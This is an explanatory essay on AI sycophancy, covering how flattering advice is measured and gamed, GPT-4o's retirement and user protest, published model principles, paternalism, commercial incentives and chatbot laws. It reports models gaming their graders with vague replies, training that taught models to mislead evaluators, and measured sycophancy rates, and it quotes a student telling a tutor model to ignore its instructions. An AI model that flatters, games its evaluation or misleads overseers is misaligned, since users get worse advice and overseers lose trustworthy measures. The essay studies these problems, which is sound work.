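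### A set of measures, and how each could go wrong

No single measure here would be enough to judge the lunch plan. A team could reasonably combine the following.

| Measure | When it gives a result | What it would find in answer A | How it could be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete questions about what users want, asked in advance | Days | Users want to hear about serious mistakes | Word the question so that people ask for encouragement |
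| Pairs of plans, one with a planted mistake and one without | Hours | It misses the drivers | Train on similar plans until the assistant mentions drivers every time |
| Expert review of a random sample of conversations about large decisions | Weeks | It is warm and clear but bad advice | Write confidently enough to convince a hurried expert, or choose lenient experts |
| An experiment with small real stakes | Days | People invest more than they would have without it | Advise everyone against everything, if the test contains only bad investments |
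| Ratings after two days and after several months | Months | Probably praise at first, then regret | Ask only people who are still subscribers, or give advice too vague to be wrong |
| A long trial with people facing the decision | A year or more | Lower savings, if enough people take the advice | Run a small trial and report that it found no significant harm |

Some of this gaming takes a dishonest manager, but training can produce much of it without anyone intending to cheat. *OdysSim* (2026) describes models trained to imitate human conversation and graded by other models. The graders took off points for mistakes, so the models learned to write short, generic replies with little to check. The researchers had to replace the scoring method and reward replies of a realistic length. An assistant trained to avoid regret could similarly learn to answer every career question with "it depends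 on your circumstances", which nobody would regret following because it recommends nothing. Zhang and colleagues also point to earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators, and expert evaluators can be misled too.

Even a simple measure of approval can change for reasons unrelated to the advice. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that people judged answers more harshly when the text appeared all at once than when the same text appeared gradually. A team that changed both the animation and the training in the same week might credit the training for a rise in approval that the animation caused.

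The usual defense is to train on some measures and hold others back, as YouTube does with some of its survey answers. For an assistant, the team could train on simulated hindsight and use the planted mistakes and the expert review to decide whether to launch. It could use the real delayed ratings only to check whether the other measures still work. The team would need to write new plans for every launch and put the mistake in a different place, such as the rent, the food waste or the permit. It would also need to keep including sound plans, to catch an assistant that objects to everything.

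## Who should decide when users want what may not serve them?

Suppose a team learns from delayed ratings and expert reviews that users like answer A but end up worse off because of it. The team still has to decide whether to keep giving it to people who want it. It could go by what users choose, follow its own written principles, or let users set rules in advance for how the assistant should treat them. OpenAI has tried a version of each with GPT-4o and the models that replaced it.

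### The user decides by choosing

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it. In January 2026 the company announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it would retire the model on February 13.

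The #keep4o protesters argued that they knew what helped them. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) rejects the idea that people liked GPT-4o because it flattered them. They describe the model as a "cognitive bridge" that helps neurodivergent people cope with a world that isn't built for them, and find it insulting when outsiders call that support an addiction. According to the movement, 75% of users said the model had increased their contact with other people. Among respondents to the movement's survey who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapist viewed this positively.

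The movement's own community ran the survey, which had 604 respondents. People who had stopped using GPT-4o because it harmed them were unlikely to take part, and the survey had no comparison group. But the protesters' argument doesn't depend on the survey. Someone who has used a model every day for a year knows things about their own life that no engineer can read in a transcript, such as whether the conversations got them out of bed. A psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed also thought that some isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, though she expected the most attached users to grieve when they lost it.

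Users can judge some kinds of help much better than others. A user can tell whether a conversation calmed them down, but not that the assistant overlooked the cost of drivers in their business plan, because they would have changed the plan if they had noticed. So the same person could be right that GPT-4o helped with their anxiety and wrong that it gave them good business advice.

A protester could fairly reply that false beliefs should be corrected with information, and that OpenAI took away the comfort along with the bad advice. The company offered a partial substitute by letting users of its newer models adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. Some users said this wasn't the same, and a few tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o.

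The share of users who selected GPT-4o on a given day, 0.1%, is a weak guide to how many would have preferred it. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that it could mean about 100,000 people. The movement objects that OpenAI counted free users, who had no access to the model. If one user in twenty had access (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Users with access also had to switch away from the default, and very few people change a default even when they would be happy with the alternative, as Meta found with its hidden like counts. The volume of the protest doesn't show how many users would have preferred GPT-4o either.

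The way OpenAI withdrew the model caused some of the anger. The movement complains that users got 15 days' notice after Altman had promised plenty. It also cites a study by Huiqian Lai in which people protested about their rights in 51.6% of cases where they had lost their choice and in 14.9% of other cases.

### The company decides by written principle

A company can instead write down how its assistant should behave and train it to behave that way. OpenAI has done this in its Model Spec and Anthropic in a document it calls a constitution. The advantage is that the company can settle the rule before an A/B test shows which answer is more popular. Publishing the rule also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the document helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". The flattering update of April 2025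 was clearly a bug by this test, and *SpecEval* (2025) uses it as an example of a model departing from its developer's specification.

The current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized it around underlying values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

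In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user would respond to overlooked facts or a chance to think again, and to raise these where appropriate. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of that regret as "a decision the user has already made".

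*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, takes a similar position. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattery and not to encourage people to use or rely on it more than is good for them. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person is, someone people return to because they benefit, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who needs working code may not want to learn programming and can rely on Claude to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to learn. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also caring whether they have support elsewhere.

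The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), since superseded, required the assistant to support people's ties to the rest of the world and to avoid any relationship that would weaken their wish for human company. Neither users nor developers could override this rule, so the assistant was not supposed to help cut a user off from their friends even if the user asked. Users could, however, override the rule against sycophancy with an explicit instruction, such as a request for praise.

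### The lunch plan and the algebra student

Both companies' principles give much the same result for the lunch plan. The user hasn't asked to be misled and would obviously want to know that every order loses money, so the assistant should mention the drivers. If the user still wants to resign, the assistant can help with the letter.

The case becomes harder if the user writes, "I know it's risky, but I only want encouragement tonight." Under the October 2025 rules, that might well count as an explicit request for praise. But the user means the ordinary risk of a new business and doesn't know about the drivers, so they haven't agreed to have that information withheld. Anthropic's question about reflection gives a clearer answer, since hardly anyone would later be glad the assistant had kept quiet. An assistant could mention the cost in a sentence and then be fully encouraging about the menu.

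A student who asks only for answers is a harder case. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 document, a developer sets up a math tutor to give hints instead of solutions. A ninth-grade student with a word problem about a garden's dimensions tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve it. OpenAI wants the tutor to refuse politely and help the student write the equation.

The tutor withholds the answer because the developer's instruction outranks the student's, so OpenAI doesn't have to decide whether answers alone would be bad for the student. In ordinary ChatGPT, with no such instruction, the same student could probably get the answer (5 meters by 8), perhaps with an explanation. OpenAI's rules therefore leave much of the decision to whoever chose the product, such as a school.

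Anthropic's test depends on what the user is trying to do. Someone who wants to become an engineer would presumably not endorse skipping algebra, while an adult laying out a flower bed just needs the numbers. Both might send the same message, so the assistant would have to guess from context or ask. Reflection doesn't always settle the matter either, because a fifteen-year-old who hates mathematics may think carefully, still want only the answer, and regret it at twenty-five.

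### Who writes the principles, and whether models follow them

A deeper problem with the test of reflection is that the assistant may influence the reflection. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* warns that "flattery changes the user". After months of hearing that their instincts are excellent, a user may sincerely endorse an assistant that keeps telling them so. A company could reduce this problem by asking people before they have used the assistant much, or after a few weeks away from it. It couldn't remove all influence, since families, teachers and advertisements also shape what people endorse.

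The principles also come from companies that nobody elected. Lawfare notes that the values in Anthropic's constitution take precedence over a user's instructions, and asks who outside the company may help shape it. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to its Model Spec. It also collects public comments and has asked people where they disagree with the new version, but commenting gives the public much less power than making the decisions would.

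The companies can reasonably reply that somebody has to choose how an assistant responds to a bad business plan. A company that publishes no principles still makes that choice through what it rewards in training, and the choice is then harder for outsiders to criticize. This justifies publishing principles, but it doesn't show that any particular ones are right.

Principles also help only if they settle difficult cases and models follow them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and gives several reasons, including that training can accidentally teach the opposite of what OpenAI intends.

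Anthropic has published figures on how often Claude falls short, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. Such judgements are debatable, especially on spirituality, where Claude can't check who is right. But the gap between subjects is large, and it suggests that Claude follows the principle least in conversations where people may most want agreement.

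### The user decides in advance

Users could set rules for their assistants before they are tempted to break them. *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* (Joshi, 2024) argues that users will have to decide how much an assistant should challenge them, because nobody else is likely to do it well. In Joshi's view, companies have little to gain from disagreeing with customers. Governments that required assistants to present other views would interfere with free speech and would have to inspect very private conversations to check compliance.

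This approach avoids much of the dispute over who knows best, because a user who writes "tell me about serious mistakes even if I don't ask" has authorized the criticism. The phone experiment showed that many people want this kind of help.

The difficulty comes when a user changes their mind. On Sunday they tell the assistant to be blunt. On Tuesday night, after a bad day, they show it the lunch plan and tell it to be nice. In the model of present bias, the Sunday request has one advantage, because the user made it when the sting of criticism wasn't immediate and so didn't give it extra weight.

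That advantage is real only if nothing else has changed by Tuesday.

| Why the user overrides the rule | Which instruction has more authority |
|---|---|
| The criticism would hurt now, and nothing else has changed | Sunday's, if the user set the rule for moments like this one |
| The user has learned something, such as that a relative is dying | Tuesday's, because Sunday's self didn't know |
| The user no longer cares about making money and wants to cook for pleasure | Tuesday's, if the change seems likely to last |
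| The user set the rule only because a survey or an article made them feel guilty | Tuesday's, or neither |

An assistant usually can't tell which row applies, and Sugden would add that neither self is the true one. A user can still make a binding arrangement, just as someone can give a friend their car keys before a party. That arrangement works because the friend knows in advance what the keys are for. Likewise, the rule has more authority if the user foresaw Tuesday's mood and asked the assistant to keep to the rule despite it.

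Ordinary settings rarely work this way. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, a later instruction replaced an earlier one of the same rank. If a saved request to be blunt has the same rank as a typed message, any later message that conflicts with it overrides it. That is sensible for most purposes, because people want an assistant to switch from French to English as soon as they ask. But it also means that the saved request is only a reminder and doesn't bind anyone.

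A company could offer a firmer option modeled on the phone experiment, in which a new limit took effect only the next day. Users could ask for gentler wording at any time, but a request to turn off warnings about serious mistakes would take effect after 24 hours, if they still wanted it. The delay would sometimes be a nuisance, so the company should use it only for people who ask for it.

Settings have two further weaknesses. Few people change them, so the company decides for nearly everyone else when it chooses the default. Many settings also control the wrong thing. A "candid" style might make answer A shorter and drier without making the assistant check the sums, and Cheng and colleagues found that a cooler tone did little to reduce the effects of approval. The company could address both weaknesses by asking every new user a concrete question, such as whether the assistant should point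 out a serious flaw in a plan when the user has asked about something else. People would then have to choose, like the employees whose firm set no default for the pension plan.

### Is it paternalistic to flatter people less?

According to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's well-known account, paternalism means interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. A critic might accuse a company of this if it trained its assistant to flatter people less. The argument runs as follows:

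1. Given the choice, users prefer flattering answers.
2. A company that trains its assistant to flatter less overrides that choice for the users' own good.
3. It is wrong to override a competent adult's choice for their own good.
4. So the company should not train its assistant to flatter less.

The first premise is true of some users, but only a little over half the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind test picked the sycophantic assistant. The premise also leaves out whether users knew they were choosing flattery. The user with the lunch plan thought answer A was an honest assessment, so they didn't choose flattery over honesty. The argument is much stronger for users who knowingly choose empty praise because they enjoy it.

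The second premise is often wrong about the company's motive. A company may refuse to praise a bad plan because it doesn't want to deceive anyone, just as an accountant may refuse to sign false figures without considering what is good for the client. It may also be protecting other people. If an assistant tells a man that he did nothing wrong to his brother, that answer can affect the brother too.

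Even a strict opponent of paternalism allows exceptions to the third premise. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, Mill thinks a bystander may seize them and turn them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, only they can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so the bystander should warn them and then let them cross.

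An assistant always has time to warn users and leave the decision to them, which gives them more control over their lives than a compliment would. Children and people in a mental health crisis may need more protection than this. Mill exempted children and people unable to look after themselves from his principle against coercing people for their own good.

So the argument fails as a defense of answer A, but it still rules out much that a well-meaning company might do, such as refusing to help with a resignation letter after the user has seen the figures, or repeating the warning in every message until the user gives up. It also protects the choice of a user who knows their poems are ordinary and wants an assistant to admire them for an evening.

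### Removing a model, changing a default, ignoring a signal

A company can depart from what users like in several quite different ways, but critics and companies often discuss them all as the same kind of interference.

| What the company does | Example | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds an option | Retires GPT-4o | Use something else, or leave |
| Changes a default | Makes the assistant candid unless the user asks for something else | Ask for something else |
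| Refuses to train on a signal | Leaves thumbs-up ratings out of the reward | Everything they could do before |

Withholding an option needs the strongest justification, because it also takes the option away from people who were right that it helped them. A company doesn't owe its customers every product forever, and old models cost money to run. But the company can give customers notice before it retires a model and keep the promises it made.

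Removing an option secretly is worse than removing it openly, because users can look for an alternative only if they know the option is gone. The #keep4o movement says that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some GPT-4o conversations to a different model without telling the people who had selected GPT-4o. The movement also says that Turley then acknowledged the switching and described it as a way to strengthen safeguards, and that Altman later admitted it had been too restrictive.

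Changing a default leaves every option open but affects many people, since most never change the setting themselves. The company can't avoid choosing a default, because having no setting is also a default. The fair way to choose is to ask which default people would pick if they understood the difference.

A company takes no choice away from users when it declines to treat a thumbs-up as a reason to train the assistant to write more answers like the one they liked. Users can still read answer A if the assistant writes it, click the thumbs-up and ask for more praise. A thumbs-up records that a person liked an answer, and few people who click it mean to say how the assistant should treat strangers, which weakens the objection that the company is ignoring their vote.

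Training on users' ratings also affects other users, as Zhang and colleagues showed in simulations. People who had asked to be told when they were wrong got flattery they never chose, because of how other people had rated responses. The autonomy objection therefore applies at least as strongly to training on approval as to ignoring it.

A company that stops rewarding its model for thumbs-up ratings can still use complaints to find answers worth checking, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Instant.

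### What pays

A company may accept all of this and still find that flattery makes money, because small changes in renewal rates have a large effect on subscription income. If a share *r* of subscribers renews each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/(1 − *r*) months, which is 10 months at 90% and 12.5 at 92%. At $20 a month, that increase raises the average income per subscriber from $200 to $250. A team that found a friendlier model with that effect would have trouble persuading anyone to give it up.

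Subscriptions also give the company some reason to be honest, because a user who loses their savings will probably cancel. But the company gets the extra renewals immediately and the cancellation only months later.

Advertising adds a different temptation, because the AI company profits when people go ahead with their plans, even if their conversations are short. A supplier of commercial kitchens would pay to appear beside a conversation about starting a lunch business, but would pay nothing once the user had read answer B and dropped the idea.

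Competition can keep companies flattering users even when they would rather not. Suppose two companies split 100 subscribers evenly when they behave alike, but one that flatters takes 10 from one that doesn't. Each company then has 10 more subscribers if it flatters, whatever the other does. If both flatter, each still has 50 subscribers and the same income as before, but their users get worse advice. If only one stops, it falls to 40.

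These figures are based on the assumption that users choose assistants that flatter them, but the real market is probably more mixed. A company could do well by serving the many people who prefer a neutral or challenging assistant. Employers who pay for an assistant want correct spreadsheets. Public ridicule of the April 2025 update also hurt OpenAI. The trap is strongest when nobody notices the flattery, because it then drives away no customers and draws no ridicule.

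In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbade its assistant to pursue revenue for the company as a goal. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI added in its March 2026 account that the company itself intends to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". ChatGPT also shows reminders to take a break during long sessions.

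OpenAI's promises are better than those most social media companies made in their early years, but they have gaps. OpenAI decides which time counts as beneficial. Its promise covers how it optimizes answers, so it doesn't rule out a target for daily users, like the one in the October 2025 memo, which counts how many people return rather than how long they stay. A model can also follow the rule against seeking revenue while OpenAI chooses between versions of it by how well they retain users. Outsiders could judge whether OpenAI keeps these promises only if it published the rewards it uses in training and the metrics it uses to decide what to launch.

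### What the law requires

A law that binds every company would remove the competitive disadvantage of being the first to stop flattering users. Existing laws deal mostly with AI companions, self-harm and children.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance or productivity. Operators must do the following:

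- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think it was
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
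- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

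An earlier draft of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use it more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, so the law doesn't restrict engagement as a goal.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and covers adults as well as children. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. They must also tell users they aren't talking to a person, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

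The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing flattery. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion app that pleads with lonely users to stay might fall under the ban if someone could show significant harm. Flattery that a model learned from thumbs-up ratings is a much harder case, because a regulator would have to show that the technique was purposeful, and the developer may not have known about it.

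None of these laws requires an assistant to mention the drivers. The user with the lunch plan is an adult who knows they are talking to a machine, and they could get answer A and write their resignation letter well before the first three-hour reminder was due.
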